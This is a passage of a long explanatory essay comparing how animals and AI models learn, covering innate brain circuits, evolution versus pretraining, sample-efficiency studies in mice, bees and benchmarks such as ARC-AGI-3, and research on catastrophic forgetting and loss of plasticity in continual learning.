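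His evidence about the cortex itself comes partly from a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control a baby's movements at birth but slowly takes over during the first year and beyond.

He also bases his argument on his view that the whole cortex uses roughly one learning method. Areas for vision, hearing and planning would then do different jobs because they have learned from different inputs. Experiments on ferrets support this. In 2000, Mriganka Sur's group reported that after they rerouted signals from the eyes to the hearing area at birth, cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual area do. The ferrets could use that area to see.

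Another argument for learning is that some brain wiring may be random. The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny cells that mix incoming signals, and Byrnes thinks each one receives a random selection of nearby inputs. If so, the same cell would carry a different mixture in every individual, and the next cells along would have to learn how to use its output, because evolution couldn't have specified it. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in this kind of wiring, but Byrnes is less sure about vertebrates.

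A reader with a background in neuroscience raised several objections in the comments. One was that evolution should have built some abilities into the cortex. Edges have been around for as long as eyes, so animals shouldn't each have to learn to detect them. Cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids researchers had kept shut. Byrnes replied that random mixing would make such built-in abilities impossible. The commenter answered that neighbouring cells in the cortex carry similar signals, so evolution could use that pattern even if the exact connections were random.

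Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how many facts he has explained using this assumption. Those explanations are some evidence for it, but other people can't easily judge how successful they are. The evidence supports his account of where newborn behaviour comes from. It is weaker for his claim that the cortex starts with nothing useful, and the experiment with closed eyelids would be strong evidence against that claim if animals had no other way to learn about edges.

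### Training before the eyes open

Some mammals may start learning before they can see. In many species, cells in the retina fire in waves during this period, as Markus Meister and colleagues recorded in young ferrets and unborn cats in 1991. Neighbouring cells fire at nearly the same time, so a brain that strengthens connections between cells that are active together can learn which signals come from neighbouring points in the eye. Chemical markers first lay out a rough map of the retina in the brain, and the waves help sharpen it. In 2003 Todd McLaughlin and colleagues found that the map stays blurred in mice that lack normal waves.

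Retinal waves may help the brain learn to process motion and edges, as well as form its visual map. Xinxin Ge and colleagues reported in 2021 that, for a short period before a mouse's eyes open, the waves move across the retina much as the scene will when the mouse walks forward. Disrupting this pattern changed how cells in the midbrain later responded to movement. In 2008 Mark Albert and colleagues trained a learning program on simulated waves, and it developed edge detectors like those in the visual cortex.

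Keeping an animal's eyelids shut doesn't stop the waves, so the edge detectors in those experiments could have been learned after all. Byrnes mentions that the waves might act as "fake sensory data". AI developers use synthetic data in a similar way. The genome would only have to specify how to make the waves, which takes far less space than listing the connections they produce.

Retinal waves, the spontaneous bursts of activity that spread across the retina before vision begins, involve both inheritance and learning. The waves are a product of evolution, but each animal still has to learn from them. A newborn has therefore already had some training, which is missed if its experience is counted only from birth. But the waves are too simple for a squirrel to learn from them what a hawk looks like.

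### Evolution and pretraining compared

Zador suggests that "supervised learning" in machines could just as accurately be called "supervised evolution". Animals improve through two nested processes, evolution across generations and learning within each lifetime. Training a network from random weights has to accomplish what both processes do in animals. This broadly supports Karpathy's comparison, but the comparison is less accurate in detail.

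A developer can copy every weight of a trained model and continue training it, but a zebra foal inherits only a genome, from which it has to grow a brain. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope considers evolution a bad analogy for AI training. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Only small changes in the mix of genes carry over to the next generation, except in species that also pass on knowledge by teaching or example.

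A large language model can also hold far more information than the human genome. Patel's example, in his conversation with Karpathy, was a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, that is 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times the genome's capacity. The gap is much wider per connection, with 16 bits for each weight in the model and about 0.00006 bits of genome for each synapse in the brain.

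Pretraining and evolution also get different feedback. In pretraining, each error shows which way to move every weight. Evolution's feedback is how many offspring an animal leaves, which doesn't show which genes helped. David MacKay calculated in 2003 that selection adds only about one bit per generation to the genome of an asexual species, though sexual reproduction can make this much faster. The feedback also rewards different things. Llama 3 can name the capital of France because that helps it predict text, but zebras aren't born knowing where the nearest river is.

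It is harder to say whether a genome is more like a model's weights or like the source code that creates and trains it. In Byrnes's view, it is mostly source code, with some finished reflexes included. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) describe the genome as a network of genes that switch one another on and off, with links whose strengths are adjusted by mutation and selection. On this account, a genome has something like trained weights, but they belong to a small network that builds the brain, much like the one in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments.

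The human genome also has room for much more than a simple learning algorithm, but not nearly enough for everything an adult knows. Karpathy's program nanoGPT defines and trains a small language model in about 600 lines, or a few tens of kilobytes. Even the 60 megabytes of the genome that selection preserves are over a thousand times larger.

Like evolution, pretraining prepares a learner to make use of its own experience. But pretraining also supplies more facts than any genome could hold. People get those facts from upbringing, school and books, so pretraining stands in for much of human culture as well as for evolution.

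Patel made a similar point when he told Karpathy that evolution gives us the algorithm for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining both fills the model with knowledge and builds circuits for learning and solving problems, such as those behind in-context learning. He thinks the knowledge may hold models back because they rely on it too much. He would like to remove much of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", which would make pretraining more like evolution.

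### What this means for Sutton and Karpathy

If Zador is right that most animal behaviour is innate, how fast a squirrel learns is a poor guide to how fast an agent without that inheritance could learn. Sutton would need something to replace evolution, such as a long automated search or years of engineering.

Byrnes's view is much more favorable to Sutton. If 90% of the brain learns from scratch, most of it does what Sutton wants a machine to do. But the other 10% directs that learning, and it contains many circuits with specific functions. Byrnes describes one that makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights, and another that increases a rat's appetite for salt after repeated shortages. Sutton's reward is much simpler, so it may leave out a lot of what makes animal learning work.

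Karpathy's case for a head start holds under both views, but the zebra example doesn't show that the head start has to be knowledge from text. A foal's head start consists of a body plan, some reflexes and a way of learning. The example is also better evidence about movement than about thought. If Byrnes is right, the circuits that let a zebra run are mostly outside the cortex, the part of the brain that matters most for the abilities people want from AGI.

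Zador advises engineers to look for better wiring. His best example is the convolutional network, whose design borrows from the visual cortex and builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues weakened this example in 2020, when they showed that a network with much less built-in knowledge of images could do better after pretraining on 300 million pictures, though it did worse with less data. Inherited structure seems to be partly a substitute for experience, so it is more valuable to a foal or a robot, which can't practice walking 300 million times, than to a company that can train on data from across the internet.

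A fair comparison also depends on the task. For running, a newborn zebra should be compared with a robot whose controller is already trained. Reading has to be learned, because writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a circuit for it. Even so, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen found that readers of very different scripts use nearly the same small patch of the visual cortex, so the brain's inherited layout affects even a skill that everyone has to learn. A six-year-old learning to read has also spent six years looking at things and several years talking. The closest machine equivalent is a network that already handles pictures and speech and is learning to connect them, rather than one that starts from random weights.

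## How fast animals and machines learn

A measured learning speed means little unless we know what the learner already knew and what the experimenter counted. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train self-driving systems for years on billions of miles of data. Comparisons like this make living things look far more sample-efficient than machines, but they leave out the sixteen or more years the teenager has spent seeing, moving about and riding in cars.

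### Mice in a labyrinth

Mice exploring a maze provide one of the fastest recorded cases of learning. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze of tunnels and left the animal alone for a night. The tunnels fork six times, which gives 64 dead ends. One dead end had a spout that gave a drop of water and then nothing for 90 seconds. The mice had no training and no sign that the maze contained water, yet all ten thirsty mice found the spout within 2,000 seconds. They knew the way after about ten drops. Late in the night, about three quarters of their runs from the entrance to the water were perfect, and the quickest took two seconds.

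A mouse at a fork has three options, since it can also turn back. Six correct choices in a row therefore amount to

6 × log₂ 3 ≈ 9.5 bits

of learning, which the mice managed within an hour or so.

Mice in standard laboratory tasks learn far more slowly. In *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues, 2021), seven laboratories taught mice to turn a small steering wheel left or right to bring a striped pattern to the middle of a screen. Of the 206 mice that started, 140 reached the required standard, after 10,800 trials and 18 days on average. The fastest took about 1,000 trials and the slowest 43,000. A choice between left and right is worth one bit. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that a mouse in their maze learns thousands of times more bits per hour than a mouse at a steering wheel.

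Part of that difference is unrelated to learning. The steering task requires a mouse to detect very faint patterns while a clamp holds its head still, and to move a picture with a wheel, which its ancestors never did. Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect that a mouse in such a box keeps giving wrong answers because it has no other way to explore. Tunnels, by contrast, are a natural home for mice. The 19 mice in the study, including some that got no water from the maze, had almost identical habits at the forks, such as how often they went forward instead of turning back. These habits made their search much more efficient than random wandering, and may be innate. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* describes a similar combination of innate and learned behaviour, in which mice learned the layout of a new arena but did not have to learn to prefer shorter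 routes to shelter.

Mouse experiments can therefore be cited to show either that animals learn quickly or that they learn slowly. The maze is better evidence of what mice can do, but the wheel is closer to what engineers usually ask of an untrained network, which is to learn an arbitrary rule from scratch.

At least five of the ten thirsty mice also improved suddenly. After collecting water for half an hour, one mouse abruptly began taking direct routes to the spout from distant parts of the maze five times as often. That is hard to explain if learning consists of a small correction after each reward. A follow-up by Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, uses computer modelling that indicates a mouse learns much of what it needs before its first reward, by building a model of its surroundings. This may explain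 the sudden improvement, and it fits Sutton's view that reward teaches an agent only a small part of what it knows.

Zheng and colleagues also tested mutant mice that lack a neocortex and a hippocampus, the structures usually credited with this kind of learning. These mice explored less efficiently and so took longer, but they still learned the route and remembered it for weeks. If Byrnes is right that the cortex contains a uniquely powerful learning method, mice don't need it to learn this route, which is one of the fastest feats of learning measured in mice.

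### What to count

The verdict depends a lot on what one counts, as a calculation for a hypothetical reinforcement-learning program in the same maze shows. The program would be able to identify which of the 127 forks and dead ends it is at, and it would keep a table with a value for every turn at every fork. The values start at zero, so it moves at random. When a turn leads to water, or to a fork where some turn already has a value above zero, the program copies that value, slightly reduced, to the turn it just made. This is a version of the temporal-difference rule. The program learns the last turn from the first drop of water and the turn before that from the second, and after six drops it has learned the whole route.

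The program needs fewer rewards than the mouse, but it wanders a great deal before each one. A random walker takes 1,278 moves on average to get from the first fork to one particular dead end. Each later trip is shorter, because the program only has to stumble on some part of the route that it has already learned. If it starts from the first fork each time, the six trips add up to

1,278 + 1,028 + 782 + 544 + 322 + 132 ≈ 4,100 moves

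A mouse makes about 2,000 moves an hour and begins to make perfect runs within its first hour in the maze.

The program receives only the number of its current location, which takes 7 bits per move, or about 29,000 bits in all. Nobody has measured how much sensory information the mouse takes in, but even a million bits per second, far below estimates for people, would total 3.6 billion bits in an hour.

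| What one counts | Mouse | Program | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | about 10 | 6 | Program |
| Moves | under 2,000 | about 4,100 | Mouse |
| Time | under an hour | under a second | Program |
| Sensory input | billions of bits | about 29,000 bits | Program |
| Earlier experience | about two months of life | none | Program |

The program beats the mice on four of the five counts, but that doesn't make it the better learner. Its author did the hardest part by numbering the forks, whereas the mice had to work out where they were in the dark. The program also can't do any other task. The mice were 45 to 98 days old and had spent that time learning to walk, smell and feel their way around, on top of whatever they inherited. They used all this in the maze, much as a pretrained language model uses what it has learned from text on a new task.

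### Bees, chicks and image classifiers

Bees also learn quickly. In *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task*, bumblebees learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign when one came with sugar water and the other with bitter quinine. They did better than chance after 20 to 30 choices and were right at least 92% of the time after 70.

Eleni Shor made a more detailed comparison with machines in 2021, as an intern at the research funder Open Philanthropy. She started from a 2004 experiment in which Shaowu Zhang and colleagues used sugar water to train honeybees to look at a sample picture, fly on, and choose the matching picture out of four. After three days and about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhang's team then replaced the four pictures with new ones, so a bee that had seen one landscape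 had to choose a different landscape over flowers and plant stems. The bees still got about 60% right, though nobody had trained them to match by category.

Shor compared the bees with a 2019 program designed to recognise new categories from one example each. The program scored 72.8% when choosing among five categories, which is slightly harder than choosing among four. She estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five. But the bees' pictures were probably harder to tell apart, and the bees saw them from so far away that each picture covered only about 20 × 20 points of their vision. She concluded that the bees and the program were roughly comparable.

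The program used far more training data than the bees to reach that level. Its training set contained 38,400 labelled pictures, hundreds of times the number of rewarded visits a bee made. But the program used less computation. Shor estimated that a bee's brain performs the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations to classify a picture, and the program about 2 × 10⁷, a thousand times fewer. She warns that her figure for the bee is speculative and that the comparison is unfair to the bee, whose brain also has to control flight and navigation, while the program only classifies pictures. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter agreed that the comparison favoured the program, and guessed that a ratio of about 20, rather than 1,000, would be a better guide to what human-level AI needs.

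It is hard to know what a wild or hive-raised animal has already seen, so the best comparisons control everything the learner sees from birth. In 2023 Lalit Pandey and colleagues made such a comparison using newborn chicks. The chicks had grown up in bare chambers where they saw only a single object, and they could later recognise it from new angles. The team built the same chambers in a video-game engine, recorded what a chick would see while moving around in them, and trained networks on the recordings. The networks also solved the chicks' recognition tasks. They needed no more data than the chicks did, although many researchers think networks of this type need especially large amounts. The task was narrow, but the study is one of the few in which animals and machines had nearly the same input.

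### Words heard and words read

A twelve-year-old has heard about 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times as many.

That ratio changes completely if one counts bits. According to a 2024 paper by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, the human senses take in about 10⁹ bits a second. A person is awake for about 4 × 10⁸ seconds in 19 years, so the total comes to

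10⁹ × 4 × 10⁸ = 4 × 10¹⁷ bits

Llama 3's training text is about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, so a young adult has taken in some 800 times more raw data than the model. But Zheng and Meister also estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second. If people take in useful information at about that rate, a young adult has taken in 4 × 10⁹ bits of it, and the model has had over 100,000 times more. Nobody knows how much of the sensory stream teaches a child anything, so these figures don't show which learner is more efficient.

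The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests what language models can learn from roughly the amount of language a child hears. Contestants train models on at most 100 million words, including transcripts of speech to children. The organisers, Alex Warstadt and colleagues, reported that the best entries in the first round scored higher on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. The result shows that a network can learn most of the grammar of English from that much language. But the tests mostly cover grammar and simple understanding of language, so it doesn't mean that these models know as much or reason as well as a twelve-year-old.

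The winner of the 2024 round trained a single network both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. The organisers found a strong relationship between how much computation an entry used and how well it did. Contestants were making up for scarce data by going over the same text repeatedly, which a child can't do with speech. For the 2025 round, the organisers limited entries to ten passes through the text.

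In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on what one child saw and heard, using 61 hours of video from a camera he wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time. The video covered only about 1% of the child's waking life, so he had far more to learn from than the network did, but he also learned to walk and talk.

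### From Atari to unfamiliar games

Video games allow a more direct comparison, because people and programs can play the same game and the computer keeps score. In 2013 a neural network learned to play Atari games from only the pixels on the screen. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls that this shocked researchers who had thought such networks too slow and inaccurate for games. DeepMind's improved 2015 version reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. It practised each game for the equivalent of 38 days, while the tester practised for about two hours.

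The 450-fold difference, which people still cite, is out of date. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which beat the human score on the median game of a standard set of 26 after only two hours of play per game. It learns a model of each game and uses it to plan ahead and to learn more from each moment of play. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues got slightly above the human level with the same amount of play and no such planning.

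People also come to their two hours of play after a lifetime of seeing ladders, keys and monsters. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this helps by redrawing a simple platform game. When they disguised its objects, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2, and explored almost at random. Disguising objects barely affected a learning program the team tested on a related game, because it had no prior knowledge of what a ladder was for. In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built general assumptions about objects, physics and goals into a program, and it learned new games nearly as quickly as people.

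The current test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Each game presents a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a set of permitted actions, with no rules and no stated goal, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain. The player has to work out what the shapes are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each level as

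(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 100%. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people who had never played the game before. A model that takes 100 actions where that person took 10 scores only 1%, so it can't do well by trying everything.

Every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% when it could also keep its reasoning from one move to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it often wrote out the game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra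 had reached 100% when it could keep its reasoning.

In July, an earlier OpenAI model scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI got 38.3% from the same model by keeping the reasoning and summarising older material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The weights were the same in both setups, so much of what looked like slow learning was forgetting.

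Developers could also train the newest models on similar puzzles once the format was public. After Claude Opus 5 jumped to 30.2% in July, the researcher Guanghan Ning tried it on puzzle games that he keeps private. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that its lead over its predecessor was much smaller on these games, and that it did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in an unusual way. Reasoning between moves also doesn't affect the score, so a model can do an enormous amount of it. Even so, a model with fixed weights can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in about as few moves as a capable person, which makes it hard to argue that such models are poor learners in general.

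### Learning from experiments

Researchers learn from experiments, which can cost far more than a move in a game. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently models and people learn from them. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing pretraining data, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each person or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same AI programmer carried them out for everyone. Each had up to 40 hours on one advanced chip.

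The score for each problem is the chip time the best expert attempt needed to reach a given result, divided by the chip time the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert used 40 hours of chip time and the model used 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03.

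The result depends on counting only chip time. The models could think as long as they liked within a five-day limit, and they had read an enormous amount of research during pretraining. The experts had years of experience, plus 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the topic. Thinking also seems able to replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while it waited for results, it often predicted the numbers and wrote down when it would abandon an experiment. It became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, though the range of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement.

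The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The problems also had quick, reliable scoring, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four problems, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, although this could be chance with so few problems. They found no truly new component in 540 of the models' solutions or in the experts' solutions.

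### Does the gap dissolve?

ARC-AGI-3 and TasteVal test models after pretraining. At that stage, models learn from new experience about as efficiently as capable people, at least on computer tasks. Most of the remaining gap in learning efficiency is in pretraining, which uses 100,000 times as many words as a child hears, and in physical skills such as driving.

A post on the forum LessWrong argues that most of the gap between human and machine learning is only apparent. It says a driving lesson only fine-tunes a learner who has had almost two decades of pretraining. Evolution adds a further head start, and the brain seems to plan with an internal model of the world in a way that language models don't yet. The post also attributes much of the gap to network size. A child has about a million brain connections for every word heard, while the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights read about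 200 tokens for every weight. Hardware limits push developers towards small networks and huge amounts of text. Some of the heavy data use is also a commercial choice, because a small model is much cheaper to run for millions of users.

Larger networks do learn more from the same data, but the standard formula for language models suggests that this has limits. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that a model's error in predicting text is

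L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the error is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. An infinitely large network would have no middle term, and could reach the same error with about 320 billion tokens. That is only about 4.4 times less data, nowhere near 100,000 times less.

The formula describes models that see each piece of text about once, so it may underestimate what a company could do with little data and plenty of computation. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on that much new text, but that the benefit then fades. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues studied how to get the best results from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. They penalised large weights about 30 times more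 heavily than usual, which kept big networks from memorising the text, and averaged the predictions of several networks. They estimated that these methods together could match the standard approach with about a fifth of the data. The 2023 Atari result also suggests that more computation can partly make up for limited data, since it came largely from a bigger network that trained on the same two hours of play many times.

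These gains are real, and they could multiply with others that nobody has found yet. But the gains measured so far are closer to a factor of 5 than to the factor of 100,000 between the number of words a child learns from and the number a model does. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied datasets in unusually big steps, so that they learn badly for a long time and then settle on solutions that generalise as people do. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely", though a company with enough computers could test it.

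### Choosing what to learn from

Some learners may need less data because they choose it. You can find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 with ten well-chosen questions about whether it is higher than some other number. If the questions are random, you will usually need about 1,500 to be sure of the answer. Pretraining is more like the second case, because the model doesn't choose what it reads next.

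Animals choose some of what they learn from. In one experiment, mice kept exploring a maze all night, long after they knew where the water was, and bees scan a pattern by flying past it before they decide. In *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, simulated bees that scanned patterns learned to distinguish them and applied what they had learned to patterns they had never seen. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* explains that the scanning movements compress what the bee sees into signals that are easier to learn from. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein let one kitten walk around while its harness pulled a second kitten along in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to put out its paws as a surface approached.

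Nobody has shown that children choose their experiences well enough to account for the whole gap, though in theory good choices could. Gwern points out that children will watch the same video hundreds of times, and recalls spending weeks making Mario jump into the first pit because he found the sound funny.

### Richer senses

Children learn from less data than language models do, and their sensory experience doesn't seem to explain why. A child hears the word "dog" with a dog in the room, whereas a model trained only on text has to work out what dogs are from other words. However, Byrnes estimates that over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, and people who are blind from birth are about as intelligent as anyone else. Gwern makes the same objection and adds that training on pictures as well as text hasn't changed how much data models need. The 2024 BabyLM results support this,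 since no entry in the part of the competition that provided captioned pictures beat the organisers' baseline models.

Unlike a model that only reads, blind people can touch, hear and act. The evidence counts against the volume of sensory data as the explanation, but it is less informative about whether a learner needs some contact with the things words refer to.

### Better learning rules

The remaining explanation is that the brain has a better way of learning, and Byrnes makes the best case for it with driving. He agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving with a self-driving company's billions of miles. But he says that no known general learning algorithm could drive like a person even after the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. If one could, he argues, someone would have done it already, since it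 would be far easier than what the companies are doing now.

Byrnes also objects to counting only a program's outside experience. Programs after AlphaZero needed less play in the real game because they practiced inside their own learned models. He still thinks AlphaZero's tens of millions of practice games matter, because a person replaying a game in their head isn't paying attention to the world, and a lifetime is too short to replay that many.

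Gwern notes that since 1949 people have been proposing learning rules that a brain could plausibly use, and that none works better than the standard method for training neural networks. The human brain also looks like an enlarged version of other primates' brains, with no obvious new mechanism. Neither point rules out a better rule that nobody has thought of.

The LessWrong post's writer replied to Byrnes that a much larger version of EfficientZero's successor, with about two years of varied driving and a few standard additions, would have a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person. It would need over a thousand times more memory than a Tesla's computer has, which would help to explain why no car company has built one. Two years of driving is several hundred times longer than a teenager's 30 hours, but the program would start without the teenager's years of childhood experience.

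## Whether language models lack the day-to-day learning that animals have

A teenager who passes a driving test keeps learning with every later trip. Every mammal keeps learning like this throughout its life, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Sutton considers this difference decisive. He said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that the phrase "continual learning" should be unnecessary because all learning is continual, and that nobody can sensibly credit a system with PhD-level expertise if it has stopped learning.

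Sutton is right that language models' weights stay fixed while they are in use, with a few exceptions. But a model with fixed weights may still get better at a job from day to day by keeping notes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts an AI agent as learning continually if experience changes its weights, the information its software saves outside them, or both, with the aim of doing better later without losing earlier abilities. Some released models already meet that definition, but Sutton would say their weights have to change too. The disagreement matters only if changing the weights achieves something that keeping notes can't.

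### Why developers don't just keep training

The obvious remedy is to train the model a little on each new experience. A network with only two weights is enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose it predicts how many acorns a squirrel will find, on a scale from 0 to 1:

prediction = a × oak + b × autumn

Here "oak" is 1 if the squirrel is at an oak, "autumn" is 1 if it is autumn, and each is 0 otherwise. The weights a and b start at 0.

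In autumn the oaks are full, so the right answer is 1. The prediction is too low and both inputs are on, so training raises both weights equally until each is 0.5 and the prediction is correct. In spring the same oaks are bare and the right answer is 0, but the network predicts 0.5. The autumn input is now off, so training can correct the error only by lowering the other input's weight, a, to 0. The next autumn, the network predicts 0.5 instead of 1, even though none of its training data contradicted the original autumn prediction.

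The network could represent both lessons, since a = 0 and b = 1 gives the right answer in both seasons. But spring training doesn't increase b. If the network instead alternates between autumn and spring examples, its autumn prediction climbs from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on towards 1. Freezing the weights would protect the autumn lesson, but with a stuck at 0.5 the network could never learn that oaks are bare in spring.

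Training a neural network on something new can make it lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, using a network that learned to add one to a number and then to add two. After a few rounds of training on adding two, it had lost most of its ability to add one. A language model has far more weights, numbering in the billions, but each still serves many purposes, so correcting one answer can spoil others.

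*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and finds that none did well at everything. In one test, the model learned three unrelated subjects in turn: how to use software tools, company finance and biology. Only one method left the model at or above its starting level in all three. It trained the model on each new subject while pulling its answers towards those of an earlier version. The same method did badly when the model had to learn which facts on Wikipedia had changed from month to month. The model learned the changes slowly, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. Reinforcement learning handled the changed facts better, but it did badly at predicting share prices from annual reports because the rewards there are so noisy.

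Companies usually avoid the problem by training a new network from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model this can cost millions of dollars each time, so companies don't do it after every conversation.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose its plasticity, which is its ability to learn new things. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, after which a network could relearn about autumn oaks as easily as it learned the first time. A network that has lost plasticity would have trouble learning any new subject, even if it remembered everything it had learned before.

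*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote, demonstrated this with a long series of tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network trained on 1,200 pictures of two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, and then labelled 200 new ones. The 1,000 kinds of object make about half a million pairs, so the researchers had as many tasks as they needed. Because the tasks were equally hard, a falling score would mean that the network was getting worse at learning.

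The network reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up evidence from individual pixels. With some settings it did worse than the linear network. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot failed in every attempt, although the task had not changed.

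Many units in these networks had gone dormant, meaning they hardly responded to anything, and others had become near copies of one another. A new network starts with varied random weights, and ordinary training seems to use up that variety. Keeping the weights small with a standard penalty on large weights let the ImageNet networks continue improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

The remedy that worked best was continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the usual procedure for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. The new version also replaces a few of the least useful units with fresh random ones as training goes on. It keeps a running score, u, of how useful each unit is:

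u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |h| × S

Here h is the unit's current output and S is the total size of its outgoing weights. The score is low if the unit's output is usually near zero or its outgoing weights are small. When the algorithm replaces a unit, it gives the new one random incoming weights but sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. It also exempts the new unit from replacement for a while, because its score of zero would otherwise make it the next to be replaced. Replacements are rare. In one experiment the algorithm replaced 1 in 100,000 units per update, or about one every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.

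That experiment required a network to learn 100 categories of picture, adding five at a time. With standard training, the network ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100. Continual backpropagation closed the gap. But training continued to include the old categories, and the ImageNet experiment tested the network only on the current pair. These results therefore show how to keep a network able to learn, but not how to stop it forgetting.

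#### Plasticity in language models

Dohare and colleagues thought a systematic study of large language models would be too expensive. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, have since run one on small models with 5 million to 314 million weights. They trained each model on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each round they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly the copy improved.

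The larger models at first got slightly better at picking up Vietnamese, by a little over 1.5% in the case of the largest. But every model eventually began to get worse. The two smallest declined after the first round, and a model with 83 million weights after the seventh. This also happened in three smaller models that trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of subject aren't the only cause. The decline begins after about

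T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, that is 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. The estimate agrees fairly well with a 2025 study by Jacob Springer and colleagues, who found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

For a model with a trillion weights, the formula gives about 540 trillion tokens. A user who exchanged a million tokens a day with it would need about 1.5 million years to reach that total. This estimate applies the formula to a model more than 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment, and learning from one example at a time might do damage faster than learning from large batches. Even so, forgetting looks like the more urgent problem for a model that learns from a single user. Loss of plasticity should matter more to a developer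 who wants to keep pretraining one network for years. Starting again from random weights doesn't help such a developer much, since *FIRE* (2026) reports that a language model reset this way did no better than one that had already lost plasticity.

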